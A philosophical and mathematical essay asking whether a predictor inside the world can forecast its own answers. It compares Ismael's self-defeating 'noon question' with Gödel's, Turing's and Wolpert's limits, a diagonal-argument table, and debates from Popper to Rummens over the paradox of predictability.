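# Can a predictor inside the world forecast its own answers? Self-prediction and Gödel's incompleteness compared

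## A database asked about its own next answer

Self-prediction means forecasting something that includes one's own forecast. Weather forecasters hardly ever face this problem, since tomorrow's rain does not depend on what they announce today. Pollsters face it a little, because voters read polls. A computer predicting the next word on its own screen faces it completely. Such a computer is an *embedded predictor*, a system that makes predictions about a world that includes those predictions. It cannot truthfully answer some simple questions about its own output, however much it knows.

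The limit looks much like a result in mathematical logic. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of rules for proving things about arithmetic, if it is strong enough, leaves some statements neither proved nor refuted. His proof uses a statement about what the rules themselves can prove, much as the computer's trouble comes from a question about what the computer itself will display. People disagree about how far the similarity goes.

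In *The Open Universe*, the philosopher Jenann Ismael gives perhaps the simplest case. Suppose programmers build a database of everything, from the laws of physics and all of accumulated science to the monkeys of Costa Rica. Anyone can ask it any question of physical fact, and the answer appears in an output channel, such as a screen. Someone then asks whether the answer about to appear is "no". Neither "yes" nor "no" can be correct, because "yes" would mean that the answer is "no", and "no" would mean that it isn't.

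More data would not help. The question asks which letters light up on a piece of equipment. Another computer could answer it truthfully, and so could this one at any other time, which is why Ismael insists that nothing is wrong with the question itself.

Ismael argues that the question must have a true answer because it is about a physical event, so it can't be treated the way many philosophers treat "This sentence is false", as having no truth value. A camera may record the screen, a person may read it and tell a friend, and current flows through the circuits differently depending on the word. Anyone who denies a truth value to "the screen shows 'no'" must also deny one to statements about the recording, the friend and the current, and in a connected world there is no natural place to stop.

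### The noon question

The phrase "the answer that is about to appear" refers to something only if an answer does appear. If the screen stays dark, it is debatable whether the question was about anything. Ismael points out that an explicit place and time can replace the self-referring phrase. The better version to work with is therefore the *noon question*, "Will the screen show 'no' at noon?" Whatever word the screen shows at noon counts as the database's answer. There are three cases.

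- The screen shows "yes". Then it does not show "no", the correct answer is "no", and the database has answered falsely.
- The screen shows "no". Then it does show "no", the correct answer is "yes", and the database has again answered falsely.
- The screen is blank. Then it does not show "no", so the correct answer is "no", and nobody finds that answer on the screen.

If the screen is blank, the question still has a true answer, and anyone in the room can see what it is. The database may even have that answer in storage, but it cannot display it at noon because doing so would make the answer false. Any other mark, such as "don't know" or an unrelated picture, has the same effect as a blank.

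In every case there is a definite fact and a definite correct answer, so none of this is a paradox in the strict sense. If *w* is the word on the screen and *c*(*w*) is the answer that is correct when *w* is there, then *c*(yes) = no and *c*(no) = yes. A truthful answer would need *c*(*w*) = *w*, which neither word satisfies. A *self-defeating question* is one like this, where giving any available answer makes that answer false.

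Ismael notes in a footnote that naming the place and time, instead of using the self-referring phrase, hides the trap. Suppose the question is about "the screen in Room 12". A database with no record that this screen is its own could treat the question as an ordinary lookup. Its answer would be wrong, and nothing in its files would explain why.

Changing one word produces a *self-confirming question*, "Will the screen show 'yes' at noon?" The answer "yes" is true because the screen then shows "yes", and "no" is true because it then doesn't. Here *c*(yes) = yes and *c*(no) = no, so the database can fail only by not answering. But accuracy gives it no reason to prefer one word to the other. Ismael regards the two questions as the negative and positive forms of *interference*, her word for the effect that giving an answer has on the facts the answer describes.

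### Sound, consistent, complete

Ismael herself makes the comparison with Gödel. She concludes that an embedded agent's picture of the world has an "essential incompleteness", and in a footnote she calls this the familiar Gödelian conclusion that any logical system powerful enough to represent itself is inconsistent or incomplete. (The footnote has "complete" instead of "incomplete", evidently by mistake.) How well the comparison holds depends on what the theorem covers, which takes a few terms to explain.

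A *formal system* is a set of axioms and rules of proof that a computer can check. It is *consistent* if it never proves both a statement and its denial, such as "7 is prime" and "7 is not prime". It is *sound* if it never proves anything false. A system that proves "2 + 2 = 5" is unsound, even if it never contradicts itself. A system is *complete* if, for every statement in its language, it proves either the statement or its denial. The standard axioms for whole numbers with addition but no multiplication are complete.

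A sound system is always consistent, because a statement and its denial cannot both be true, but a consistent system can be unsound. *Incompleteness Ex Machina* (Oberhoff, 2019) gives the example of a country's leader who tells the world there is nothing to worry about while a nuclear reactor is on fire. He is lying, but he does not contradict himself unless he later confesses.

In these terms, a database that shows either word at noon is unsound on that question, and one that shows nothing is incomplete. Consistency is barely involved, because a single wrong word is false but doesn't contradict anything else the database has displayed. So the database can't be both sound and complete on the noon question, whereas Gödel's theorem, in its modern form, assumes consistency, which is a weaker condition than soundness.

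### What Gödel proved

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, the first incompleteness theorem is that any consistent formal system in which one can carry out a certain amount of elementary arithmetic has statements in its language that it can neither prove nor refute. Just seven axioms about counting, adding and multiplying provide enough arithmetic for the theorem to apply.

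Ismael's one-line version of Gödel is too broad because it leaves out the theorem's conditions. The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* discusses the collection of all true sentences of arithmetic, which is sound, consistent, complete and rich enough to describe its own sentences. The theorem doesn't apply to this collection because no mechanically checkable list of axioms generates it. Ismael's example also fits the theorem awkwardly, since a database of all the facts resembles this collection at least as much as it resembles a set of axioms. Gödel's theorem allows the collection to be complete, but the database still could not answer the noon question correctly, even if it somehow contained every truth in the universe.

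The proof takes some system, call it *S*, and gives each of its formulas and each of its proofs a code number. In the coding that the same textbook uses, the formula 0 = 0 becomes 2¹ × 3⁵ × 5¹ = 2430. "These lines prove that formula" then becomes a relation between numbers, and *S* is able to check relations between numbers. By a diagonal argument, which applies a description to itself, Gödel then constructed a sentence *G* for which *S* proves

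*G* ↔ ¬Prov(⌜*G*⌝)

where ⌜*G*⌝ is the numeral for *G*'s code and Prov means "has a proof in *S*". In words, *G* is true if and only if *S* contains no proof of *G*. People usually paraphrase *G* as "I am not provable in *S*". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy advises some caution with the paraphrase, because the formula guarantees only that the two sides are true or false together. It does not make them mean the same.

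Suppose *S* proves *G*. Then a proof of *G* exists, and since *S* can check proofs, *S* also proves that *G* has one. By the equivalence, *S* then proves not-*G* as well, so *S* is inconsistent. A consistent *S* therefore does not prove *G*, and *G* is true because it is true whenever *S* does not prove it.

The other half, that *S* does not prove not-*G*, is harder to show. Suppose *S* does prove not-*G*, which amounts to "a proof of *G* exists". If *S* is consistent, there is no such proof, and *S* can prove of each number separately that it does not code one. So *S* proves that a proof of *G* exists while ruling out every number that could code it. As in the reactor story, the claim is false but leads to no contradiction. Gödel needed a stronger assumption than consistency to exclude this case. Soundness is enough, and so is a weaker condition he introduced, ω-consistency, which forbids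 exactly this pattern.

J. Barkley Rosser removed the extra assumption in 1936 by changing the sentence. Oberhoff paraphrases Rosser's sentence *R* as "For every proof of me there exists a shorter disproof". Suppose *S* proves *R*, and take the shortest proof. If a shorter disproof exists, *S* is inconsistent. If none exists, *S* can check the finitely many shorter strings, find no disproof, and so prove that *R* has a proof with no shorter disproof. But that is not-*R*, so *S* is again inconsistent. The same reasoning in the other direction shows that *S* is inconsistent if it proves not-*R*. Because this search is finite, unlike the one in Gödel's version, the argument only needs to assume that *S* is consistent.

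One detail of the theorem supports the comparison with the screen, and another weakens it. The first is that a sentence is unprovable only relative to a particular system. Adding *G* to *S* as an axiom gives a larger system that proves *G* in one line but has an undecidable sentence of its own. Similarly, the second computer can answer the first one's noon question but not its own.

The self-confirming question fits less well, because the database could show either word and be right, whereas the closest sentence in logic has only one possible outcome. That sentence, *H*, is true if and only if *S* proves it. Leon Henkin asked in 1952 whether such a sentence is provable, and, as *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* recounts, Martin Löb answered in 1955 that it is, for any sufficiently strong system. A consistent *S* therefore cannot prove the denial of *H*.

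Computer science has a companion result called the halting theorem. No program can correctly determine, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop on that input. If one could, a programmer could build a second program that uses the first to predict its own behavior and then does the opposite, running forever if the prediction is "stops" and stopping if it is "runs forever".

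Most textbooks credit this theorem to Alan Turing's 1936 work, though *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (2024) asks whether he proved it. Incompleteness follows quickly. If a sound and complete system could reason about programs, a computer could settle every halting question by searching through all possible proofs until it found one for "stops" or "runs forever", which the theorem rules out. In *What If Turing Had Preceded Gödel?*, Oberhoff (2024) calls mathematical logic primarily an investigation of computation and only secondarily of arithmetic. On that reading, comparing Gödel's theorem to a computer with a screen is more reasonable than it may sound.

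### One limit or two

At noon the screen is blank, and the true answer is "no". *G* is true, but *S* contains no proof of it. In both cases an outsider can state a truth that the system cannot produce without making it false. Are the two cases the same?

One view is that the noon question is Gödel's theorem in physical form, with the display in place of the proofs and the same diagonal argument behind both. A second view is that the limit is causal and only resembles Gödel's, because displaying an answer changes the world it describes, while proving a theorem doesn't change the numbers. A third view is that the limit comes from requiring a yes or no answer, and that a predictor allowed to announce a probability can often find one that is still right after the announcement. A fourth view, based on how people make decisions, is that someone who is still choosing has no forecast to get right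 or wrong, because they are deciding what to do instead of predicting it.

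## The view that this is Gödel's theorem in physical form

We can turn a formal system *S* into a machine by having a computer work through the possible proofs in *S*, shortest first, and display each theorem on a screen as it finds it. The search never finishes, but every theorem of *S* eventually appears. Gödel's sentence *G* is true if and only if the screen never shows it, so the machine either displays a falsehood by showing *G* or leaves out a truth by never showing it. The noon question has the same two outcomes, but it concerns what the screen shows at noon rather than what it ever shows.

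The match is close but imperfect, since a power cut would also keep *G* off the screen without affecting what *S* proves. A better argument for treating the two limits as one is that the same short proof covers Gödel's theorem, Turing's theorem and the database. This argument doesn't depend on any particular machine.

### One table for four results

F. William Lawvere published the general form of the proof in 1969 in the language of category theory, which studies mathematical structures through the maps between them. Yanofsky's 2003 paper *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points* restated it using only sets and functions. This version amounts to an argument about a table.

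Each row of the table belongs to a responder, which could be a database, a program or just a set of numbers. There is one column, and so one question, for each responder. Write *f*(*s*, *t*) for the response that *t* gives to question *s*. Suppose there is also a rule α that changes every possible response into a different one, as swapping "yes" and "no" does. Mathematicians call a response that α leaves unchanged a fixed point of α, so the assumption is that α has none. Now read down the diagonal, where each responder meets its own question, and reverse every entry:

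*g*(*s*) = α(*f*(*s*, *s*))

No row of the table is the same as *g*. If row *t* were, its entry in column *t*, *f*(*t*, *t*), would equal α(*f*(*t*, *t*)). Then α would have a fixed point, contradicting the assumption that it has none.

| | Question A | Question B | Question C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responder A | yes | no | no |
| Responder B | yes | yes | no |
| Responder C | no | yes | no |
| Reversed diagonal | no | no | yes |

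The last line differs from A's row in the first column, from B's in the second and from C's in the third. A fourth responder could give exactly those responses, but adding it would also add a fourth question, and the new reversed diagonal would differ from its row in the fourth column.

The same table gives four results, depending on what goes into it.

| | Rows | Columns | Entry | Reversed diagonal |
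|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cantor | the sets in a list of sets of whole numbers | whole numbers | whether the number is in the set | numbers that are not in the set with the same number |
| Turing | programs | codes of programs, used as inputs | whether the program stops on the input | programs that don't stop on their own code |
| Gödel | formulas with one gap | codes of such formulas | whether *S* proves the formula with the code in the gap | formulas that *S* doesn't prove of their own code |
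| Noon question | databases | the noon question about each database's screen | the word the database gives | the correct answers |

Georg Cantor's case is the simplest. For any list of sets of whole numbers, the reversed diagonal is a set that is not on the list, so no list contains every set of whole numbers.

Turing's case is the halting theorem. If a program could compute every entry in the table, the row for the program that does the opposite of its own prediction would be the reversed diagonal, which is impossible.

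In Gödel's case, let *U*(*x*) be the formula "*S* does not prove the formula with code *x* when applied to its own code". *U* is true in exactly the columns where the reversed diagonal has "yes". Its row in the table shows what *S* proves about *U*, and no row matches the reversed diagonal. The mismatch is in *U*'s own column, where the sentence is *G*, so *G* is either true but not provable in *S*, or provable but false. If *S* is sound, it proves no false sentence, so *G* is true and *S* does not prove it.

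To get Gödel's sentence, Yanofsky uses the contrapositive of the theorem. If the reversed diagonal has a row in the table, then α has a fixed point. He fills the table with sentences instead of "yes" and "no", and α turns a sentence into the claim that *S* doesn't prove it. *S* can express the reversed diagonal, so this time it has a row. α therefore has a fixed point, which is a sentence equivalent to the claim that *S* doesn't prove it.

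In the noon case, a database can answer questions about other screens at eleven o'clock, but the word on its own screen at noon is its answer about itself. The rule α, called *c* in the previous section, turns the word on a screen into the correct answer about that screen. The row of correct answers is therefore the reversed diagonal, and no database produces it. This remains true if a blank counts as a third response, because α turns "blank" into "no" and still has no fixed point. Yanofsky handles the "strong liar" in the same way. Some people dismiss "This sentence is false" as meaningless, but dismissing the strong liar, "This sentence is false or meaningless", in that way would make it true.

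The scheme also explains why the self-confirming question is harmless. For that question, α maps every word to itself, so every word is a fixed point and the theorem doesn't apply.

The proof does not need the diagonal. Yanofsky proves a second version in which the altered entries can lie anywhere, as long as every row has at least one. He asks whether self-reference really plays a role, but does not answer. The database argument seems to require, for each database, a question whose correct answer depends on that database's response and is the opposite of it, but the question doesn't have to mention the database by name.

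### A program that has its own description

A simpler explanation might be that the database fails at noon because it can't contain a complete description of itself. That description would have to include a description of itself, and so on without end.

The regress is not real, as a short instruction shows:

Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

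Anyone who obeys the instruction prints all of it, because it contains a template and a rule for using the template, and those are enough to rebuild the whole.

Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem makes this general. In the form that Yanofsky derives from Lawvere's scheme, for any computable procedure *h* that turns the code of one program into the code of another, there is some code *n* such that programs *n* and *h*(*n*) compute the same thing. A programmer can choose *h* so that program *h*(*n*) has the number *n* written into it and uses that number in any computable way. Program *n* then behaves as if it had started with its own code. If it only prints that code, it is a self-reproducing program.

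A programmer can therefore write a program that takes its own full code, tries to work out which word it will print, and then prints the other word. Even with complete information about itself, the program never prints anything, because it would have to print the opposite of whatever it printed.

Rice's theorem, another consequence, extends the argument to nearly every question about what programs do. Suppose someone offers a program that decides whether other programs have a property that some have and others don't, such as printing "yes" when given the number 7. A programmer can write a program that runs this decider on its own code. If the decider reports that the program has the property, the program behaves like one without it, and otherwise it behaves like one with it, so the decider is wrong about this program.

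### Wolpert's devices

In *Physical limits of inference*, Wolpert (2007) removed programs, proofs and codes from the argument. He asked what any device that predicts, observes or remembers can get right about a universe that contains it.

Let *U* now be the set of all histories of the universe that the laws of physics allow. A physical quantity Γ has some value in each history, so it is a function on *U*. An inference device is a pair of such functions, a setup *X* and a conclusion *Y*. The setup is how someone has configured the device, including the question they asked it. The conclusion is +1 for "yes" or −1 for "no", and each answer occurs in at least one history. The device *infers* Γ if, for every value γ that Γ can have, there is a setup *x* such that the device correctly answers "Is Γ equal to γ?" in every history where it has that setup.

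Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, gives an example with only three histories.

| History | Setup *X* | Conclusion *Y* | Quantity Γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 1 | +1 | 1 |
| *b* | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| *c* | 1 | −1 | 2 |

Setup 1 tests whether Γ is 1. It leaves histories *a* and *c*, and the device correctly answers "yes" in *a* and "no" in *c*. Setup 2 tests whether Γ is 2. Only *b* has that setup, and there the device correctly answers "no". So the device infers Γ, although with setup 2 it could hardly have gone wrong. Wolpert counts even answers that are right by accident. This makes his main results stronger, because they are about what devices can't do.

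Every device fails to infer at least one quantity, its own conclusion *Y*. When Γ is *Y*, the device correctly answers the self-confirming question, "Is *Y* equal to +1?", under any setup. To guarantee a correct answer to the noon question, "Is *Y* equal to −1?", it would need a setup under which *Y* = −*Y*. No such setup exists, because *Y* is either +1 or −1 and neither is its own negative.

The awkward question can be, on its face, about the state of the universe rather than the device. Suppose the universe is deterministic and, as in classical mechanics, two different states never lead to the same later state. Let *H* be the set of noon states that follow from all the states the universe could be in at eleven o'clock with the device displaying "yes". At ten o'clock, ask the device whether the universe will be outside *H* at noon, and let it answer at eleven. If it displays "yes", the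 universe will be inside *H*. If it displays "no", the universe will be outside. The device therefore gets the question wrong even if the programmer has loaded the correct answer beforehand.

Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every position and force in nature and could see the future as plainly as the past. Wolpert concludes that Laplace was wrong "in a limited sense". The qualification is needed because the theorem doesn't apply to an intellect outside the universe, and because for any single quantity there is some device that infers it. But no device inside the universe can infer everything. Giving the intellect a thousand assistants, and an overseer to choose among them, doesn't help, because together they form one larger device with a conclusion of its own.

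Computing power is irrelevant because the proof does not depend on how the device gets from *X* to *Y*. It applies equally to a pocket calculator and to an oracle, an imaginary device that can solve the halting problem. It also does not rely on chaos, quantum uncertainty or the speed of light.

Wolpert also shows that two devices can't infer each other if any setup of one can occur together with any setup of the other. Suppose we ask Bob whether Alice will conclude "yes", and Alice whether Bob will conclude "no". Bob is right only if their answers are the same, and Alice is right only if they differ, so either could be right but not both.

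He illustrates this with a grid in which every cell holds a purple particle and a yellow one, each with its spin pointing up or down. The purple device's setup is a choice of row, and its conclusion is the purple spin. For the yellow device, these are a choice of column and the yellow spin. The purple device infers the yellow one if the two spins agree throughout one row and are opposite throughout another. The yellow device could infer the purple one only if the same were true of two columns. That is impossible, because every column crosses both of the rows just described and so contains both agreeing and opposite spins.

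Nothing in the grid computes or refers to anything. Wolpert says that his theorems hold even though the devices are in no sense capable of self-reference, and he calls some of the proofs "almost trivial". He presents the result as an analogue of the halting theorem, not as the same theorem. Because the proof assumes so little, the limit is very hard to escape, but the proof also leaves out most of what Gödel's theorem is about.

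### An experiment that records the opposite

Wolpert's theorem guarantees that some question defeats a given device, but it doesn't include instructions for building equipment. Wani, Perales-Eceiza and colleagues gave such instructions in August 2026, in *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control*. Their predictor receives a complete description of a laboratory experiment and must forecast, by a fixed deadline, which bit the experiment will record. Their method turns any such predictor *A* into an experiment that proves *A* wrong.

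1. The experiment's controller obtains the experiment's own description, which Kleene's theorem makes possible.
2. It runs *A* on that description and receives the forecast *b*, which is 0 or 1.
3. It sets the equipment so that the recorded bit is 1 − *b*.
4. It runs its own computation in reverse, which clears its memory and leaves only the record.

If *A* is reasonably fast, the experiment is too, since its size and running time grow only polynomially with the predictor's.

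In the proposed optical version, a single photon enters a Mach–Zehnder interferometer, a device that splits the photon's path in two and then recombines the halves. With a phase shift φ on one path, the photon reaches the first detector with probability cos²(φ/2), so a shift of 0 always sends it to the first detector and a shift of π always sends it to the second. The controller runs the predictor, reads the predicted detector, and applies the shift that sends the photon to the other one. The phase has to settle before the photon arrives, so the design allows for a delay line. Real optics would add errors. With an interference contrast of 98 percent, about one photon in a hundred would go to the wrong detector and make the forecast right by accident.

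Quantum mechanics contributes nothing to the argument, as Wani and colleagues themselves make clear. A relay and two light bulbs would do.

A deterministic predictor is wrong about this experiment no matter where the predictor is run, even on a laptop in another building the day before, because the copy inside the experiment produces the same forecast. Whether a predictor is "embedded" therefore depends less on where it is than on whether its forecast, or a copy of it, affects the outcome. A different predictor could easily forecast the experiment by running *A* and reversing the result.

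Wani and colleagues argue that randomness doesn't help either, since the controller reacts to whichever bit the predictor produces. This is correct for the copy of the predictor inside the experiment, but a second copy outside, with its own random bits, would sometimes disagree with the one inside and so predict correctly.

The construction works only if the equipment meets a routing condition, which the paper calls reflective closure. The predictor must have access to the description of the current experiment as data, and its output must be able to reach a control that affects the record during the same run. The remedy is what Wani and colleagues call a "Gödel-safe" architecture, in which the description of a run has no causal route to any control that can affect that run's record. The controller may still react to sensors, and it may analyse its own program for a log or for later runs.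 But it cannot adjust itself mid-run by inspecting its own instructions, for example when its command queue is getting long.

The paper is a proposal and reports no experiment or new data. Its claim covers only the worst case, so a predictor could still be right about every experiment that a laboratory would ordinarily have reason to run. Present-day hardware could support the forbidden path but doesn't enable it by default. The quantum error-correction systems discussed in the paper already satisfy the safety condition because their decoders read measurement results, not their own programs.

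### Claims that go further

Physical agents can predict themselves in some cases, such as the self-confirming question. A less artificial case is a database whose programmers have scheduled a weather map for noon. It can correctly announce the map at eleven, as long as the announcement doesn't change the schedule.

Wolpert rejects an earlier claim of this kind, that a prediction about a narrator's future can't account for how learning it will affect the narrator. He argues that adaptive control theory refutes this claim. Engineers build controllers that choose an action by calculating what will happen if they take it, so the forecast already includes the effect of the calculation. His theorem instead rules out a guarantee that a device will correctly answer both yes-or-no questions about its own conclusion.

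Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, makes a different claim, that an agent can't in general compute how far ahead its own predictions are reliable. The setting is chaotic systems, in which small errors grow exponentially. If a measurement has error ε and errors grow at rate λ, predictions stay within a tolerance δ only until about

*T* = (1/λ) log(δ/*C*ε)

where *C* is a constant. Better measurement buys surprisingly little. If errors grow tenfold every five days, a measurement a thousand times more precise adds only fifteen days. So far this is standard. Ganguly then argues that an agent can't compute its own limit for arbitrary chaotic environments, because it would have to check its predictor over all times and all starting points. He connects that task to the halting problem and to Gödel's second theorem, according to which a consistent system of sufficient strength can't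 prove its own consistency.

Ganguly only sketches the proof. To show that the problem is as hard as the halting problem, he would have to show how a solution to it would settle whether any given program stops, and he doesn't. His own formula also seems to count against the claim. If λ and *C* are known, no prediction lasts beyond *T*, so the agent has only a limited time to check, whereas the halting problem is hard because there is no limit on how long one may have to wait. The claim could still be true, perhaps because the constants are unknown or because there are infinitely many starting points, but the paper doesn't prove it.

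Even a full proof would have little bearing on the noon question. An agent that announces "my forecasts are good for nine days" doesn't normally change how long they are good for. If Ganguly is right, the agent fails to find this fact even though it stays the same during the search. The database at noon can easily find the fact it needs, but it fails because its answer changes that fact.

### What a shared proof establishes

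Some writers take the common scheme to show that all of these results have the same content. Yanofsky writes that his examples are "really saying the same thing", namely that things get into trouble when they deal with their own properties. According to *Hilbert's tenth problem, Gödel's incompleteness, Halting problem, a unifying perspective* (2018), theorems such as Cantor's and Gödel's "merely result from" the existence of a suitable mathematical structure. Ismael's description of the database's gap as the "familiar Gödelian conclusion" fits this view.

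The scheme explains why more data and computing power don't help, why an outsider can give the answer, and why a bigger database has its own noon question. All three points are familiar from Gödel's proof.

But the scheme covers such varied results that fitting it doesn't show what a result is about. It covers Cantor's theorem, which is about the sizes of infinite sets, not prediction or provability. It also covers the puzzle of the village barber who shaves exactly those villagers who don't shave themselves, which is solved by concluding that no such village exists. The bibliography of *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem* (2025) even includes a paper that presents Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a result about continuous maps, as a corollary of Lawvere's.

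Most of the difficulty in Gödel's proof also lies outside the scheme. Reversing the diagonal is easy, but constructing the formula *U* and the sentence *G* requires showing that a language about adding and multiplying can express "*S* does not prove this". A language with addition alone is too weak. This step is why Gödel's theorem is an unexpected result about whole numbers. The noon question needs no comparable step, because pointing at a screen is enough, and its answer tells us nothing about whole numbers.

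The clearest reason to keep the two limits apart is that a system can escape either one and still be subject to the other. A database of all arithmetical truths, as noted earlier, escapes Gödel's theorem but not the noon question. Conversely, if an engineer cuts the path between a predictor and the equipment whose behavior it forecasts, the argument of Wani and colleagues no longer rules out the predictor being right every time. But if the predictor also proves theorems from a fixed set of axioms, cutting the path does not make its arithmetic any less incomplete.

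A defender of the identity could reply that Gödel's theorem is the wrong one to compare. Alfred Tarski proved that no formula in the language of arithmetic picks out exactly the true sentences of arithmetic. His theorem also follows from Lawvere's scheme, and it does apply to the collection of all truths. It is a better match because it doesn't depend on axioms or computation. But it still doesn't explain the engineer's cut, because no wire runs from a sentence of arithmetic to the numbers it describes.

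## The view that the limit is causal rather than logical

Some predictions affect the things they predict, and some philosophers think that this causal influence explains the whole limit. Their usual example is a box with a red light and a green light. Someone tells the box which light it will flash, and it flashes the other one. The box is a simple *counterpredictive device*, a machine that receives a prediction of what it will do and does the opposite. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, calls it "perfectly mundane", since it only has to turn one of two inputs into one of two outputs. In *The Open Universe*, Ismael imagines offering $10,000 to anyone who stakes a dollar and correctly predicts a switch of this kind. She would never have to pay, because the bettor must reveal the prediction to the switch.

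The box becomes a puzzle if the universe is deterministic, meaning that the laws of physics and the complete state of the universe at one time fix its state at every later time. A predictor that knows the laws and the complete state at 11:00, and has unlimited computing power, should then be able to work out which light will flash at noon. Determinism seems to allow such a predictor and clearly allows the box. But if the predictor has to tell the box its prediction at 11:59, the prediction will be wrong. Philosophers call this the paradox of predictability.

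The predictor can announce "red" and the box can then flash green without breaking any law of nature. A contradiction appears only if we also assume that the predictor is never wrong. Ismael compares this to time travel, because a perfect prediction in a deterministic world is like information from the future, and here a machine that will prevent the event receives that information. She borrows an example from the philosopher John Earman, a rocket that can fire a probe into its own past. A safety switch stops the launch if a sensor has detected the returning probe, so the rocket fires the probe if and only if it doesn't fire it.

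The usual way to avoid a contradiction in such loops is to suppose an accident, such as the sensor failing or the time traveler slipping on a banana peel before he can kill his grandfather. A world with perfect predictors and counterpredictive boxes would need an accident every time the two met, and its initial conditions would have to guarantee them all. Ordinary deterministic laws don't restrict initial conditions in this way, so Ismael concludes that determinism never allowed a perfect predictor.

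### From Popper to Lewis and Richardson

In 1950, Karl Popper gave three arguments that a machine can't fully predict its own future, according to *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (Rummens and Cuypers, 2009). Two are about whether a machine can describe its own describing, or contain enough information about itself. The other applies Gödel's theorem. Suppose a computer will be asked tomorrow whether the information it then holds is consistent. Gödel showed that it can't settle such a question, and Popper argued that it therefore can't predict today whether it will be able to answer.

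Rummens and Cuypers reply that a predictor of physical events need not consider mathematical questions. An engineer can build one that prints an error message instead, and that message is a physical event the machine can predict. They add that Popper himself seems to admit that his arguments are not fully convincing. Another of Popper's points has held up better. As Takács explains in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, once a system has information about its predictor, what the system does next depends partly on the predictor, so the predictor can't forecast the system without forecasting itself.

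Donald MacKay, writing from 1960 onwards, applied this to the brain. He supposed that the brain is as mechanical as clockwork and that a computer can obtain all the relevant facts about it without disturbing it. The computer's prediction may be correct as long as the person never hears it. Hearing it changes the brain, so the prediction is then based on outdated facts. MacKay concluded that a free choice is "logically indeterminate" until the person makes it.

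His conclusion depends on an unusual idea of truth. According to Rummens and Cuypers, MacKay counted a prediction as true only if it would hold whether or not the person was told about it, and whether or not they believed it. By that standard, "she will miss the train" can't be true if a warning would have made her hurry. Rummens and Cuypers find this highly implausible, and it is hard to disagree, since most events would have gone differently if something earlier had been different.

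In 1965, Michael Scriven added a motive by considering someone who wants to falsify every prediction about themselves. Nobody tells this person the prediction, but they have the same information and ability to calculate as the predictor, so they work it out and then do something else. Scriven inferred that the information must imply either a false prediction or none, and he called this an essential unpredictability in human behavior.

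Rummens and Cuypers think he confused two meanings of "imply". In a deterministic world, the information does imply what the person will do, in the sense that the person's behavior follows logically from it. But the predictor can't derive this conclusion and deliver it as its prediction, because the derivation is itself a physical event, and the person's behavior depends on its result.

It also isn't obvious that both sides in Scriven's version have time to finish calculating, since the person has to simulate the predictor, who is simulating the person. Rummens and Cuypers list the 1966 reply by David Lewis and J. S. Richardson among several papers that trace the paradox to limits on how fast the two sides can calculate. They also credit Lewis and Richardson with separating two problems that Scriven had treated as one: how to predict someone about whom we know everything, and how someone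 can stay unpredictable by acting at random when the predictor has limited information.

A deadline for handing over the prediction removes the race between the predictor and the box. If the predictor must print a color at 11:59, the box has a minute to react, however much time and computing power the predictor had beforehand. Without a deadline, an extremely fast predictor could win by waiting until the box no longer had time to respond, but Rummens and Cuypers doubt that this would count as prediction. Speed still matters when the device has to simulate the predictor. The 2026 construction by Wani and colleagues is essentially Scriven's version with this gap filled, because its predictor must stop by a fixed time and the experiment has the resources to run a copy of it.

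### Prediction from outside and from inside

Rummens and Cuypers's own explanation begins with an observer outside the universe. Let *u* be the complete state of the universe at eleven o'clock, *P* the prediction that a machine inside the universe prints at 11:59, and *A* what the box does at noon. Because the universe is deterministic, there are functions *g* and *h* such that

*P* = *g*(*u*) and *A* = *h*(*u*)

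An outside observer who knows *u*, *g* and *h* can work out both values and form a separate prediction, *P*\*, which is correct if *P*\* = *A*. Since *P*\* is not an event in the universe, the observer can always choose it to match *A*.

The machine inside is correct only if *P* = *A*. But the laws already fix *P* and *A*, so this requirement is a third equation in two unknowns and may have no solution. For the red and green box, *A* = not-*P*, so success would require *P* = not-*P*. For a box that flashes whichever light the machine names, *A* = *P*, and every prediction succeeds. Alvin Goldman imagined a "book of life" that correctly describes everything its reader will do, including reading the book. Rummens and Cuypers accept that some universe might contain such a book, but only as a fluke.

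Having the right answer doesn't help this machine, just as it doesn't help the database. Suppose the machine is programmed to print "red" whenever no prediction would be correct. Anyone who knows this rule can infer that the box will flash green, and so can the machine. Rummens (2022), in *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability*, points out that the machine can store "green" in its memory as a physical record and a correct prediction, which becomes wrong only if the machine reveals it.

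No box can defeat the outside observer in this way, not even a cleverer one built to work out *P*\* and do the opposite. The box's only information about *P*\* is that it equals what the box itself will do, so the box would have to do the opposite of what it does, which is impossible.

Ordinary prediction succeeds inside the universe because most events hardly depend on the prediction. An astronomer's computer exerts some gravitational pull on Jupiter, but nobody needs to correct the planet's predicted position for it. Rummens and Cuypers call this near-independence causal uncoupling. It is never complete, because that would require what Popper called a "one-way membrane", which lets information in but no influence out. No such membrane can exist, because gravity and electromagnetism have unlimited range.

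### The total state

Rummens and Cuypers show that their machine fails even with all the relevant information. Ismael argues that it couldn't have had that information in the first place.

Her argument is easiest to see in Newton's physics. Suppose a predictor has a list of every particle it has ever detected, with positions and velocities. The list doesn't determine what will happen even a second from now, because something not on it could arrive and change the forces. The future follows from the list only if we add that nothing else exists, and a predictor can collect facts forever without establishing that.

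In special relativity we can measure what the predictor is missing. Nothing travels faster than light, so an event can depend only on things that had time to reach it. Physicists call the region containing them the event's past light cone, because it forms a cone in a diagram with time running upward. At ten o'clock, the past light cone of the noon flash includes everything within two light-hours of the box. If a predictor is next to the box at eleven, its cone at ten o'clock includes only what is within one light-hour.

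Between the two cones is a shell, one light-hour (about a billion kilometers) thick, of things that could affect the flash but that the predictor cannot know about at eleven. Using older data doesn't avoid the problem, because the shell is just as thick at every earlier time. The contents of the larger cone completely determine the flash, but no predictor has all of them in its past until the flash occurs.

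Ismael describes information about the total state of the world as information from the future because, in relativity, observers moving differently disagree about whether the distant events in the shell come before or after eleven o'clock here. She therefore rejects the view that these events have already happened and that news of them is on its way.

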